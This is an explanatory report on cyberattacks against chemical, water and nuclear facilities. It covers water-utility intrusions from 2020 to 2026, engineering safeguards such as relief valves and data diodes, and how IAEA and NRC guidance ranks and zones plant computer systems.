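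The intrusion makes an overfill a thousand times more likely to end in a release. The 1 in 100 chance of a release applies only once the intruder has got into the plant, learned the process and defeated two layers of protection. Those steps are most of the difficulty, so an attempted attack is less likely than that to succeed.

The yearly rate of releases from attack also depends on how often such intrusions happen at a given tank. If they happen *A* times per year, the rate is *A* × 0.01. This equals the accidental rate of 0.000001 per year when *A* is 0.0001, or one intrusion in 10,000 years. If intrusions were more frequent than that, attack would be a bigger danger to the tank than accident. Across 10,000 similar tanks, the threshold is one fully successful intrusion a year. No publicly known intrusion has done all of this at any chemical plant, so the recorded rate is far below the threshold.

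The historical rate of attacks is not enough on its own to put into the formula. Engineers can estimate how often a valve sticks because they have seen thousands of similar valves, and because the causes stay much the same from year to year. But there are only a handful of cases of attacks, each against a different kind of plant, and the number of attempts depends on wars, grudges and the cost of tools, all of which can change within months.

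Unlike faults, attackers also learn from failed attempts. The Triton group allegedly revised its attack and tried again after the first version tripped a controller. An attacker also chooses the target, so a PFD of 0.01, which is an average over all the occasions when a plant might need a layer, may not apply to the one occasion the attacker creates. A higher integrity level for the SIS doesn't help much here. A SIL 3 system is more reliable than a SIL 1 system when parts wear out, but both may fail every time if somebody has changed their programs.

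The relief valve's figure remains more accurate than the others in a cyberattack, but it still assumes normal service and the kind of event the valve was designed for. The table is most useful for comparing designs, because it shows which layers of protection remain when the software can no longer be trusted, but it cannot predict how often people will die.

### Designing for an intruder who is already inside

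If nobody can estimate how often attackers will get in, defenders can assume that they will and limit what they can do. Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, has built a method called consequence-driven cyber-informed engineering on this assumption. According to *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed engineering* (Oberhaus, 2025), researchers there spent years finding and closing vulnerabilities in energy systems before deciding that they could not patch every one. They wanted a "physical backstop" that would work even after a break-in. Natanz supports their assumption, since malware got into its control systems even though they had no internet connection, probably on a removable drive.

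A team using this method first identifies the few events the organisation could not tolerate, then maps the equipment and suppliers each one depends on. Next, it works out what an attacker would have to know and reach to cause the event. Finally, it changes the plant so that this path no longer exists or no longer leads to disaster. In one project with a large natural gas company, the team began with thousands of miles of pipeline and narrowed its focus to a handful of compressor stations and digital assets that needed better protection.

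Idaho National Laboratory's *Cyber-Informed Engineering Implementation Guide*, which sets out a broader version of the approach, calls the resulting changes "deterministic mitigations", meaning they limit the consequences by design instead of relying on someone detecting the attacker. The term is a little strong for a device like a relief valve, which still fails occasionally, but a plant can at least measure a mechanical device's failure rate.

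An engineer might add a hard-wired trip to the ammonia tank. If the trip works independently of the relief valve and also has a PFD of 0.01, the chance of a release after the intrusion falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. Keeping less ammonia on site would limit how much could escape even if every layer failed.

Non-digital safeguards have their own drawbacks. A simple relay gives no signal when it breaks, so staff have to test it. Each additional trip can stop production when nothing is wrong, and fitting one to an existing plant may require a shutdown. These drawbacks are probably why the method concentrates on the worst few events and leaves the rest to ordinary security.

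A plant can apply much of the same thinking without a national laboratory, because it already has a list of its hazards. In a process hazard analysis, a team goes through the plant section by section, asking what could go wrong and what would prevent it. Security reviewers can then go through that list and check whether somebody could use software to produce each cause and disable each safeguard. If somebody could cause a serious release and disable every safeguard against it this way, the plant needs at least one safeguard there that software cannot alter. The review may still miss some attacks, because teams usually write these lists with accidents in mind, one fault at a time. They may have left out combinations of faults that would almost never happen by chance but that a person could cause deliberately.

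There is little independent evidence on how much any of this reduces risk. Oberhaus, writing for the laboratory, calls the first trial, at the utility Florida Power and Light, a success but gives no measurements. By July 2025 the programme had received more than $40 million in federal funding since 2018 and had carried out more than 35 training and security engagements, mostly with leading American utilities and defence sites. The case for the approach rests mainly on its logic, which is sound, and on process engineers' use of relief valves, which long predates concern about hackers. A small waterworks is unlikely to have had one of these engagements or to have process engineers on staff.

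## How far have intruders got in water and chemical-dosing systems?

Intruders have reached the controls of water systems in several countries, and in 2026 some rewrote programs meant to shut equipment down and warn operators. But there is no public case of a confirmed intruder changing the chemical dose in water that people then drank. No known intrusion has released chlorine stored at a waterworks, either. Such a release would be closer to a chemical plant accident than badly dosed tap water is.

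### Why small utilities are easy to reach

To supervise scattered wells, pumps and towers, a water utility or its contractor often connects the programmable logic controller (PLC) at each site to a cellular modem. If the controller plugs straight into the modem, anyone on the internet may be able to find it. According to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026), this direct connection was the most common arrangement among the systems attackers targeted in July. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) warned that some utilities may not know about all their modems, because a vendor or contractor can install one without documenting it and routine scans can miss it.

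In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Several states report cyberattacks as spy agencies suspect Iran is targeting water* (2026), Alec Davison, an analyst at WaterISAC, the water sector's centre for sharing threat information, said the July attackers used unsophisticated methods on controllers that often had weak passwords or none. Many small and medium-sized utilities leave security settings to a contractor, and some contractors keep the default password. Contractors may also give several customers similar networks, according to the FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), a notice issued with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). An attacker who gets into one town's system can then try the same method in another.

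Much of this is due to a lack of money and staff. Bonnie Keeler, who directs the University of Minnesota Water Resources Center, said that every pump, tank and tower has its own IT and sensors, and that water infrastructure has long been underfunded. Many cities also have an ageing workforce and must compete for IT staff.

About 420 of the roughly 151,000 water plants in the United States belong to WaterISAC. Joshua Corman, a resilience expert at the Institute for Security and Technology, told the Inquirer that this meant under half a percent were paying attention to cybersecurity. That is too harsh, since a utility can protect itself without joining, and only about a third of the plants serve homes all year. Even if all 420 members were in that third, they would make up less than 1% of it. *Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help* (Teale, 2026) reports that the Water Watch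 Center, which opened in August 2026 to help utilities with security, had heard from more than 100 systems by late November.

CISA stressed that attackers were targeting water organisations of all sizes, including large ones. Some intruders don't need to find an exposed modem. In 2019 a former employee of a Kansas water facility logged in with credentials that nobody had revoked and tried to threaten the safety of the drinking water, according to CISA's *Ongoing Cyber Threats to U.S. Water and Wastewater Systems* (2021). He failed, but he had an insider's advantage, as Vitek Boden did at Maroochy.

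### Two reported attempts to change the chemicals

In April 2020 intruders attacked the controls of several Israeli water facilities. In *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question*, a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, Nikita Shah describes this as an Iranian attempt to poison the supply by raising chlorine levels. A second attack, on agricultural pumps, followed in July. Yigal Unna, then head of Israel's National Cyber Directorate, said the April attack could have put the wrong proportions of chlorine or other chemicals into the water. Iran denied involvement. The public evidence that the intruders meant to raise chlorine levels consists mostly of officials' statements, so it is hard to tell how close they came to doing so.

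The best-known case, at the water plant in Oldsmar, Florida, is probably the weakest. On 5 February 2021, an operator there reportedly saw the pointer moving by itself on the screen. Someone had raised the setting for sodium hydroxide, a caustic chemical that plants add in small amounts to make water less acidic, to far above its normal level. The operator restored the setting at once. Bob Gualtieri, the county sheriff, publicly described the incident as a hack through remote-access software. He added that the water would have taken more than a day to reach customers, and that other checks would have caught the change first.

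In 2023 Al Braithwaite, Oldsmar's city manager at the time of the incident, called it a non-event and said an employee had probably caused it by mistake. The FBI said it could not confirm that a targeted intrusion had started the incident. This does not prove that the employee did it, but Oldsmar should not count as a confirmed attack. Whatever the cause, the plant's software apparently accepted a setting far outside the normal range, and the first barrier to work was a person at the screen.

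### Pumps, tanks and a dam, 2023 to 2025

In November 2023 a group calling itself CyberAv3ngers began breaking into PLCs made by the Israeli company Unitronics. The US government considers the group part of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. The controllers were open to the internet and still had their default passwords, according to CISA's *IRGC-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit PLCs in Multiple Sectors* (2023). The attackers left a message on the screens declaring all Israeli-made equipment a legitimate target.

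Iranian-affiliated attackers compromised at least 75 controllers across several industries, not all of them at waterworks, according to the FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026). Besides defacing screens, they replaced the controllers' working programs with their own. In Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, they reportedly shut down a pump on a drinking-water supply line, according to Sophos' *Iranian Cyber Av3ngers Compromise Unitronics Systems*.

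In January 2024 a water tank in Muleshoe, a small town in Texas, overflowed after someone took over its controls remotely. The town lost some water, and staff switched to manual control. A pro-Russian group, the Cyber Army of Russia Reborn, posted a video of itself changing settings on Texas water systems, and the US Treasury sanctioned two of its members that July. The Virginia Department of Health's *Cybersecurity Awareness Month* summarises a later federal warning that lists the group among several that exploit screen-sharing connections left open to the internet, in some cases causing physical damage.

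In a similar intrusion in April 2025, somebody opened a valve at a dam in Bremanger, in western Norway, and released extra water for about four hours before anyone stopped it. They reportedly got in through a weak password. The river could carry far more than the extra water, and nobody was hurt. In August the head of Norway's security service, Beate Gangås, blamed pro-Russian hackers and said such operations aim to cause fear. Intruders had also reached the controls of a dam in New York in 2013, but its gate was disconnected for maintenance at the time.

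These intruders moved water rather than chemicals, and several of them publicized what they had done. Other attackers keep quiet, as in the hack of a water system in Guam that Microsoft detected in late 2022 and US intelligence agencies later traced to China (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Water systems are ripe for cyberattacks, experts warn after suspected Iranian hacks*, 2026). The public record therefore probably overrepresents attackers who want publicity.

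### Altered safety logic in the 2026 Iranian campaign

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. On 7 April the FBI, CISA and five other US agencies published advisory AA26-097A, which contains the count of 75 devices but mainly concerns a newer campaign. Since at least March, a group of hackers affiliated with Iran had been disrupting internet-connected PLCs in local government, water and energy. They altered the controllers' programs and the data on operator displays, and some victims lost money or had to interrupt operations. The advisory first covered Rockwell Automation equipment, and the agencies later widened it to Schneider Electric, Siemens and possibly other makes.

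The findings in the 22 July update are more worrying. At one American victim, the attackers loaded a program that kept the controller working normally but overrode the instructions that held the process within safe limits. The FBI and CISA also found that the attackers' changes had switched off important shutdown and alarm functions, so a process could become unsafe with no warning to staff. Kurt Gaudette, head of intelligence at Dragos, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that operators in this situation see normal displays and get no alerts.

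In the ammonia tank example, this would be like one intrusion disabling both the control system and the alarm. In Aliquippa and Muleshoe, staff could at least see that something was wrong. The tank's relief valve would still work, and so would a separate safety instrumented system (SIS) if the attackers had not reached it, but a small pumping station may not have an SIS.

The agencies did not report that any process became unsafe or that anyone was hurt. They did not identify the victim whose safe limits the attackers overrode, or its industry, so it may not have been a waterworks. The altered programs were on ordinary PLCs, and the advisory does not report an intruder in a separate SIS. Still, this is the clearest official evidence since Triton of someone tampering with the functions that keep a process safe. Unlike the Triton attackers, these intruders did so without crashing the controller.

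Unit 42's *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (30 November 2026) describes the same change over a longer period. Unit 42 is the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks and worked with Siemens' product security team. The researchers found that CyberAv3ngers had moved from defacing screens to manipulating safety controls during a sustained campaign against water, wastewater and energy organisations in the United States and Britain. Palo Alto sells protection for industrial systems, so it has an interest in the threat looking serious. The report fits the agencies' findings, but both may rest partly on the same incidents, so it adds less than a fully independent investigation would.

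AA26-097A repeats some of the advice that followed Triton. Owners should take controllers off the open internet and keep any physical mode switch in the run position. The July update adds that staff should check the program before turning the switch, because otherwise they may lock in the attacker's version, and that a backup may contain the malicious changes too. In August the NSA (2026) and other agencies also warned about attackers using AI-generated scripts against Siemens controllers.

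### The July attacks on American water systems

Four days after the update, attackers began hitting water systems in Minnesota. They targeted more than 30 on 26 and 27 July, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (2026). By 30 July, utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents to the FBI, and by early August at least 12 states had been affected.

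These attackers mostly locked operators out by changing the controllers' passwords and network addresses. Operators could no longer monitor the equipment or, in some cases, control it. The effect depended on whether the controller ran the equipment or only monitored it, and on whether staff could take over by hand. Some utilities lost water pressure or had flooding.

In Braham, Minnesota, the attackers disabled the controls of the city's well and treatment plant, according to LevelBlue. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that public works staff isolated the system, restored a backup and restarted the plant in about 90 minutes, while the water tower supplied residents. Plymouth, a larger Minnesota city, lost its cellular links to two water towers and several sewage pumping stations, but staff kept service running manually. Two New Jersey utilities also kept service running manually,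 without interruption to customers.

In Clayton County, near Atlanta, staff discovered a pump station failure in the middle of the night, according to OPB's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026). The water authority told customers to boil their water and restored service within hours, once tests confirmed the supply was safe. Such notices were precautionary and followed losses of pressure, according to Axios' *Cyberattacks target water systems in at least 12 states* (2026). Pressure normally keeps untreated groundwater from seeping into the pipes. By 4 August there was no sign that drinking water in the affected areas had become unsafe.

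The first national figure came from CISA guidance, which *CISA Warns Water Utilities* (Paganini, 2026) dates to 21 August. CISA had observed malicious activity against more than 100 internet-exposed water and wastewater systems in July. Some accounts turned this into 100 utilities or 100 municipalities, but one utility can have several exposed systems, and an attacker can target a system without getting in. *Mapping Iran's Cyberattack on American Water Infrastructure* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reproduces a CSIS count by state that adds up to 51 attacks in five states, 36 of them in Minnesota. That count is incomplete, because at least 12 states reported attacks.

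CSIS credits manual operation and backup water with preventing severe effects "such as flooding or contamination", but utilities had told the FBI about flooding. No contamination is known to have occurred. One organisation found altered programs on controllers at several of its sites, which may be more serious than the flooding, but the FBI did not report what the alterations would have done.

### Who carried out the July attacks?

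The official position on the July wave differs from that on the earlier campaign in AA26-097A. Seven agencies attribute the earlier campaign to Iranian-affiliated hackers. The FBI and CISA notices on the July wave do not name a country, and as of early December 2026 there appears to be no formal US attribution for it.

There has been plenty of informal attribution. Within days, investigators thought Iranian hackers were probably responsible for the Minnesota attacks, but they cautioned that this was preliminary and that somebody might be posing as Iranian, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *US Sees Iran Likely Behind Cyberattack on 30+ Minnesota Water Systems*. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that by 10 August US intelligence agencies were blaming the IRGC. On 31 July, President Trump had said he did not think there had been an Iranian cyberattack and blamed Minnesota's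 government.

A group called APT Iran claimed the Minnesota attacks and said it was working with CyberAv3ngers, but this does little to establish who carried them out. The FBI lists APT Iran as another name for CyberAv3ngers, so the two may be the same people, and CISA noted in 2023 that CyberAv3ngers had falsely claimed other attacks. The sanctions the US imposed on Iranian hackers on 24 August don't attribute the attacks to anyone. Greig (2026) reports in *US sanctions Iranian cyber actors as UK discloses power plant attack* that the sanctions targeted a team inside Iran's intelligence ministry, which is separate from the IRGC, and that the recent charges against four of the men related to email accounts.

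Shah points to Iran because targeting water systems and PLCs fits the country's past behaviour. This is reasonable, and the wartime timing supports it. But almost anyone could copy an attack on exposed controllers with poor passwords. The July attackers also mainly locked operators out, whereas the intruders in AA26-097A had edited programs more quietly, on a different family of Rockwell controllers. Iran is the most likely culprit on the public evidence, but it is less clear whether the same team ran both campaigns. Minnesota officials were not sure that a single actor was behind even the attacks in their own state.

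Shah sees the July attacks as opportunistic disruption, meant more to frighten the American public than to escalate the war. If Shah is right, the attackers may never have tried to contaminate water.

### What the intruders changed

| Case | Access gained | Process altered | Chemical dose altered | People harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, 2020 | Controls at several water facilities | Limited disruption reported | Attempted, according to officials | None known |
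| Oldsmar, 2021 | Operator display, if there was an intruder | Sodium hydroxide setting | Setting changed, then reversed before it affected the supply | None |
| Unitronics campaign, 2023 | At least 75 devices in several industries | Programs replaced; one supply pump reportedly stopped | None reported | None known |
| Muleshoe, 2024 | Remote control of a water tank | Tank overflowed | None reported | None known |
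| Norwegian dam, 2025 | Valve control | Valve open for about four hours | Not applicable | None |
| AA26-097A campaign, 2026 | Controller programs and displays | Shutdown and alarm logic disabled; safe limits overridden at one victim | None reported | None known |
| July wave, 2026 | Some of the 100 or more systems targeted | Operators locked out; pressure loss and flooding | None reported | None known |

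Intruders gained deeper access between 2020 and 2026, but the known physical effects stayed modest. Most successful attackers stopped or started something, which takes little knowledge of the plant. The intruders who overrode safe limits in 2026 had first copied programs from the controllers they attacked, which would have given them some idea of what each controller did. At most plants, an intruder would need more than that to hurt anyone by changing a setting.

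### What limits the harm from a wrong dose

A treatment plant adds chemicals with a dosing pump, which feeds a small, steady amount from a tank into the water. An intruder may be able to change the pump's speed setting, but the pump cannot exceed its maximum flow rate. The amount in the tank limits the total added until someone refills it.

An overdose would also be diluted by the much larger volume of water passing through the plant, and the treated water usually spends time in storage before it reaches a tap. At Oldsmar, by the sheriff's account, this delay gave staff more than a day to notice. Many plants have instruments that measure the treated water continuously, and staff test samples by hand, so an overdose could be detected before anyone drank it.

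The federal advisory that followed Oldsmar recommended building in physical safeguards, such as limits on the size of the chemical pump and its reservoir, gearing that stops a valve from moving too fast, and pressure switches. The ODNI's *Recent Cyber Attacks on US Infrastructure Underscore Vulnerability of Critical US Systems* (2024), from the office that oversees US intelligence agencies, also advises utilities to install safety systems that are independent of the control system. Physical safeguards suit small utilities because an engineer can work out the worst dose the equipment could deliver without knowing anything about hacking. If that dose would be dangerous, installing a smaller pump may reduce the risk more than improving the firewall.

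These limits depend on how the plant is designed. A small pump can be relied on to limit the dose only if somebody chose it with the worst case in mind. Testing counts as a separate layer only if it does not depend on the controller that the intruder has altered. An instrument that reports through that controller could show a normal reading whatever is in the water, much like the stuck gauge at Buncefield. Testing samples by hand avoids this problem but takes longer to reveal a bad dose than a continuous instrument would.

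Pump and tank sizes also protect only against overdosing. If treatment stops or the pipes lose pressure, the utility has to rely on stored water, testing and a boil-water notice, as Clayton County did in July.

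## Could a cyberattack cause a radiological release, and what does nuclear guidance require?

No publicly known cyberattack has released radioactive material from a nuclear site. To cause a release from a reactor, an attack would most likely have to stop fuel cooling and keep staff from restoring it another way. Nuclear operators plan for intruders in much more detail than most small water utilities do. Much of that planning follows guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body linked to the United Nations. Only national law can make the guidance compulsory.

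### What has to fail at a reactor

A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms. Nearly all the radioactive material this creates stays in the fuel, inside sealed metal tubes. In a large release, the fuel typically overheats until the tubes fail, and the material then escapes from the steel vessel and the building around it. The IAEA's *Computer Security Techniques for Nuclear Facilities*, its 2021 guidance for operators, lists three safety functions that prevent this: controlling the nuclear reaction, removing heat from the reactor and the fuel store, and confining the radioactive material.

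Shutdown is probably the hardest of these to prevent. Control rods absorb the neutrons that keep the reaction going, and in most designs they drop or shoot into the core when the protection system loses power. A crash in that system would tend to stop the reactor, much as a crash stopped the Saudi plant in 2017. Many older reactors trigger shutdown with relays or analogue electronics, which nobody can reprogram over a network.

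Cooling depends more on computers. After shutdown, the fuel keeps giving off heat as the products of fission decay, at roughly 6 to 7% of the reactor's full heat output at first and about 0.5% a day later. A reactor that makes 3,000 megawatts of heat would still produce around 200 megawatts just after shutdown and 15 megawatts a day later. Most plants need pumps, valves and electricity to remove this heat. At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011, the running reactors shut down as designed when the earthquake struck. But the earthquake cut the power lines, the tsunami flooded the emergency generators, and three cores melted.

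A reactor's external power lines matter because the grid runs on its own OT, which the plant doesn't control. In June 2026 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, suggested that the layout of these lines may need to be reviewed, according to World Nuclear News' *Military action near nuclear plants puts external power needs in spotlight* (2026). He was answering a question about military action, but a plant that loses grid power needs its generators whatever the cause. Since Fukushima, many regulators have also required operators to keep portable pumps and generators.

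Containment is mostly concrete and steel, although valves have to close the pipes that run through it. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, about half the core melted, but the containment held nearly all the radioactive material. The accident also shows how much safety depends on what operators can see. A light on the control panel made it appear that a relief valve had closed when it was stuck open, so the operators misjudged the state of the reactor and cut back the emergency cooling water.

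Tampering with software could help cause any of these functions to fail. Software alone seems unlikely to cause a large release at a plant with sound mechanical backups and a crew who know what the reactor is doing. False readings are more worrying because they could lead the crew to interfere with equipment that is still protecting them.

### The harm from Chernobyl and Fukushima

The worst release on record came from Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, in 1986. A power surge destroyed the reactor, which had no full containment building. In most reactors today, the reaction slows as the cooling water boils away, but in Chernobyl's it tended to speed up. Two workers died on the night of the accident, and 28 more workers and firefighters died of acute radiation sickness within months, according to UNSCEAR, the UN's scientific committee on radiation. By 2005, doctors had diagnosed more than 6,000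 thyroid cancers in people exposed as children or teenagers, and 15 of those patients had died. Contaminated milk probably caused many of the cancers.

Estimates of the other cancer deaths are based on the assumption that risk is proportional to dose, even at low doses. On that basis, the World Health Organization projected in 2006 that up to 4,000 of the roughly 600,000 most exposed people would eventually die from these cancers, or up to 9,000 people if a wider area was included. Researchers cannot distinguish these deaths from the much larger number caused by ordinary cancers.

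Nobody died of acute radiation sickness at Fukushima, and UNSCEAR has found no health effects among residents that it can attribute directly to radiation. In 2018 Japan's government accepted that one worker's death from lung cancer was related to radiation exposure. The evacuation did much more harm. More than 50 hospital patients died during it or soon afterwards. Fukushima prefecture has recorded more than 2,300 disaster-related deaths, mostly among elderly people, though some of them had been displaced by the earthquake and tsunami rather than the nuclear evacuation.

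Two accidents are a small sample, but judging from them, a reactor release would probably kill few people quickly, and the eventual toll would depend a good deal on how officials handled the evacuation.

### Spent fuel, fuel plants and medical sources

Operators keep used fuel in deep pools of water, which cool it and shield staff from radiation. Most of it gives off far less heat than a core that has just shut down, so a pool that loses its cooling usually takes days to become dangerous, and workers can top it up with a hose. After some years, operators can move the fuel into dry casks, which lose heat to the surrounding air without pumps that an attacker could switch off.

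Plants that enrich uranium, make fuel or reprocess it are more like chemical works. In 1986 a cylinder of uranium hexafluoride burst at a plant in Oklahoma, and the corrosive fumes, rather than radiation, killed a worker. In 1999 an accidental chain reaction at a fuel plant in Tokaimura, Japan, killed two workers. Reprocessing leaves liquid waste that needs constant cooling, and a tank of it exploded at a Soviet site in 1957 after its cooling failed.

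Hospitals and factories use sealed radioactive sources to treat cancer, sterilise equipment and inspect welds. *Defensive Computer Security Architectures for Facilities with Radioactive Materials* (Herdes, White and colleagues, 2021) notes that sabotage at these sites cannot cause the most severe consequences possible at a nuclear power plant. It discusses computers that guard the sources against theft. In one monitoring system supported by the US government, the innermost enclosure contains a radiation sensor and tamper detectors, and can send data out without accepting commands from outside.

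An attack on such a system would be more likely to help a thief than to cause a release by itself, but theft can be deadly. In 1987, in a theft that involved no computers, scavengers in Goiânia, Brazil, took a caesium source from an abandoned clinic and broke it open. Four people died and about 250 were contaminated.

### Five incidents at nuclear operators

Apart from Stuxnet, which damaged centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant, the best-known nuclear cyber incidents did little or nothing to physical equipment.

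In January 2003 the Slammer worm, which spread across the internet at random, got into the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio through a consultant's network and then the owner's corporate one. Its traffic clogged the plant's control network, and staff could not use a display of reactor safety readings for 4 hours and 50 minutes, according to *The Cyber-Nuclear Security Threat* (Giaurov, 2017). The worm did not affect the equipment that shuts down or cools the reactor. The reactor had already been shut for almost a year for repairs, and staff still had analogue instruments.

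In August 2006, operators at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama shut down a reactor by hand after two pumps that circulate water through the core stopped. The pumps' controllers had stopped responding, and investigators suspected that excessive traffic on the plant's network was the cause. Nobody found evidence of an attack. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) did not class the pump controls as safety equipment, and the safety systems still worked. This is the only one of the five incidents in which a network problem forced a running reactor to stop.

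In December 2014 hackers posted Korea Hydro and Nuclear Power's designs and manuals online and demanded that the company close three reactors. South Korean prosecutors later blamed North Korea. The company said its reactor controls were unaffected, and there is no sign that the hackers reached a safety function. The stolen documents could still help an attacker learn how the plants work.

In September 2019, malware was found on a computer at Kudankulam, a nuclear power station in southern India. The computer was on the administrative network, which was separate from the reactor controls, and the operator said that plant systems were unaffected. Security researchers linked the malware to North Korean hackers. A plant official had publicly denied an attack a day before the parent company confirmed the infection, so operators' assurances should be treated with caution. In the Korean and Indian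 cases, those assurances are most of the public evidence that safety systems were untouched.

The company that runs Sellafield, a site in England that stores and treats nuclear waste, pleaded guilty to breaking its security plan between 2019 and 2023. A court fined it £332,500 in October 2024. Among other failings, the company had not arranged the required annual security checks on its operational technology (OT). The Office for Nuclear Regulation, which brought the prosecution, said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the weaknesses, so no safety function is known to have been affected.

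This record is consistent with the view that hacking a nuclear plant is hard, but does not prove that view. Giaurov quotes a security specialist, then at a Hamburg lending company, who called nuclear cyberterrorism an illusion because terrorists would struggle to find skilled people, get regular information from inside the site and bypass all its layers of security. Stuxnet's costly development supports the point about information, though insiders and states would have less trouble getting it.

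### What the IAEA asks of governments

The top level of the IAEA's guidance is *Computer Security for Nuclear Security* (NSS 42-G, 2021), which is for governments and covers radioactive sources used in medicine and industry as well as nuclear plants. It recommends that each state write a national strategy, put a named authority in charge, make cyberattacks on nuclear systems a crime and keep its threat assessment up to date.

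The state also has to decide how to regulate. A prescriptive regulator lists the measures operators must take, which makes inspection easy and may suit sites where both the threat and the possible consequences are low. But the regulator then bears most of the responsibility if the list is inadequate. A performance-based regulator sets the goal and lets each operator choose its own measures. This is more flexible, but both the regulator and the operators need real expertise. The IAEA suggests that a state could combine the two, using performance-based rules where an attack could do the most harm.

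The guidance for facilities, NSS 17-T (Rev. 1), explains how an operator should organise its protection. The IAEA's *Computer Security of Instrumentation and Control Systems at Nuclear Facilities* (NSS 33-T, 2018) covers the systems that measure and control the plant, from development to maintenance.

Unlike the treaties on nuclear sabotage, these documents do not bind states. They use "should" to indicate what the IAEA regards as international good practice. Grossi writes in the foreword to the series that the vast majority of member states have adopted the guidance for use in national regulations. In those states, domestic law may well require operators to take the same measures.

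### From functions to levels and zones

Under NSS 17-T, an operator first lists every function the facility must perform, such as shutting down the reactor or checking who enters a building. The operator does this without considering the equipment, so that an important function isn't left out because it runs on an old or unremarkable machine. The existing safety analysis helps but is not enough, because it doesn't cover every malfunction an attacker could cause, and chemical plants' hazard lists have the same gap.

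The operator then ranks the functions by the worst consequence that interference with them could have. The IAEA's scale runs from no consequence to severe, which includes theft of nuclear material and unacceptable radiological consequences. Each state decides what level of radiological harm is unacceptable, and its nuclear security must prevent harm at that level. A function can also rank higher because other functions rely on it. A radiation detector that protects staff might rank low for safety but higher for security if it would also detect someone carrying nuclear material out.

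The IAEA treats an unnoticed change in what a system does as worse than odd behaviour that operators can see, and odd behaviour as worse than outright failure. Staff who see a blank screen at least know to look elsewhere, but those at Buncefield got no such warning from the stuck gauge.

Likelihood matters less in the IAEA's 2021 guidance than in a chemical plant's release calculation. The IAEA defines risk as a combination of likelihood and severity, but at the time it knew of no internationally accepted method for quantifying security risks. Under the guidance, if interference with a function could lead directly to the most severe consequences, the operator should give that function the top ranking regardless of any other factor.

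Next, each function receives a computer security level, and the systems that perform it take on the same level. The IAEA illustrates this with five levels for a nuclear power plant. It expects operators to adapt them to their own sites:

| Level | Example | Why it gets this level | Main limits on connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reactor protection system | Interference could expose people off site to radiation | No incoming network data; no remote maintenance |
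| 2 | System that adjusts reactor power | Interference could weaken safety in normal operation or the handling of an emergency | Data flows outward, apart from acknowledgements and controlled signals; no remote maintenance |
| 3 | Plant information displays | No radiological effect expected, but possibly a major effect on operation | No internet access; remote maintenance case by case |
| 4 | Work permits and maintenance records | Could affect plant performance in the longer term | No internet access; remote maintenance under controls |
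| 5 | A computer for staff email | No effect on safety or plant performance | Fewest limits |

Finally, the operator groups systems that share a level into zones, each with a physical and an electronic boundary. One level can have several zones, so duplicate safety systems can be placed in separate zones, and an intruder who gets into one does not automatically gain access to the other. Separate teams should set the requirements, carry them out and check the result.

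Suppose a reactor's protection system sits in a locked room near the core, and staff monitor it on a screen in the main control room. The system is assigned level 1 because it shuts the reactor down before an accident develops. But the cable to the screen leaves the locked room, which breaks the rule that a level 1 zone's network must stay inside its physical boundary. The IAEA solves this by treating shutdown and monitoring as two functions. The shutdown equipment stays in its room at level 1. The screen becomes a separate system, for instance at level 2, and receives its readings through a data diode, which lets data through in only one direction.

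A data diode lets the protection system send readings to a screen but receive nothing back. An intruder who took over the screen could show staff false readings but could not alter the shutdown logic through that connection. The diode is suitable only if the protection system needs no information or action from outside. The system that adjusts reactor power needs commands from the control room, so it could not work behind one. The operator would instead isolate the network carrying those commands from everything at levels 3 to 5.

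The Saudi plant in the Triton attack would have failed this test, since intruders reached its safety controllers from the office network. But even a zone with no permanent network connection needs occasional updates from a disc or memory stick, and the IAEA warns that attackers can use these to get in. Attackers probably did so at Natanz.

Level 3 looks too lenient for displays at some plants, given that a misleading indicator contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island. The IAEA accepts a less strict level where staff can get the same information from an analogue instrument or by checking in person. A plant without those alternatives ought to assign its displays a stricter level, and the IAEA's method of counting dependencies between functions would support this.

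### The binding American rule

Section 73.54 of the NRC's regulations requires operators of American power reactors to protect their systems against cyberattacks that corrupt or expose data, block access to it or disrupt equipment, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. Operators must work out which systems need this protection and maintain a security programme for them. In April 2003 the NRC ordered operators to deal with additional kinds of cyberattack, and in 2006 it proposed a permanent rule, according to its *Protection of Digital Computer and Communication Systems and Networks* (2021). The final rule followed in 2009.

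The rule covers safety, security and emergency preparedness, along with supporting equipment whose compromise would harm any of them. Including emergency preparedness makes sense given Fukushima, where much of the harm came from the evacuation. In 2014 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, asked the NRC to narrow the rule to equipment that matters for preventing radiological sabotage, but the rule still covers the wider list.

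The American rule and the IAEA guidance both begin with functions and consequences. The main difference is that the NRC can inspect an American plant and penalise an operator that falls short. Herdes and colleagues note that the two also number their levels in opposite directions, with the strictest being level 4 for the NRC and level 1 for the IAEA.

The NRC requires operators to provide "high assurance" of adequate protection against attacks up to the design-basis threat, an official description of the attackers a plant must be able to withstand. This gives operators a definite standard, but an attacker more capable than those described may get past the defenses of a plant that complies fully.

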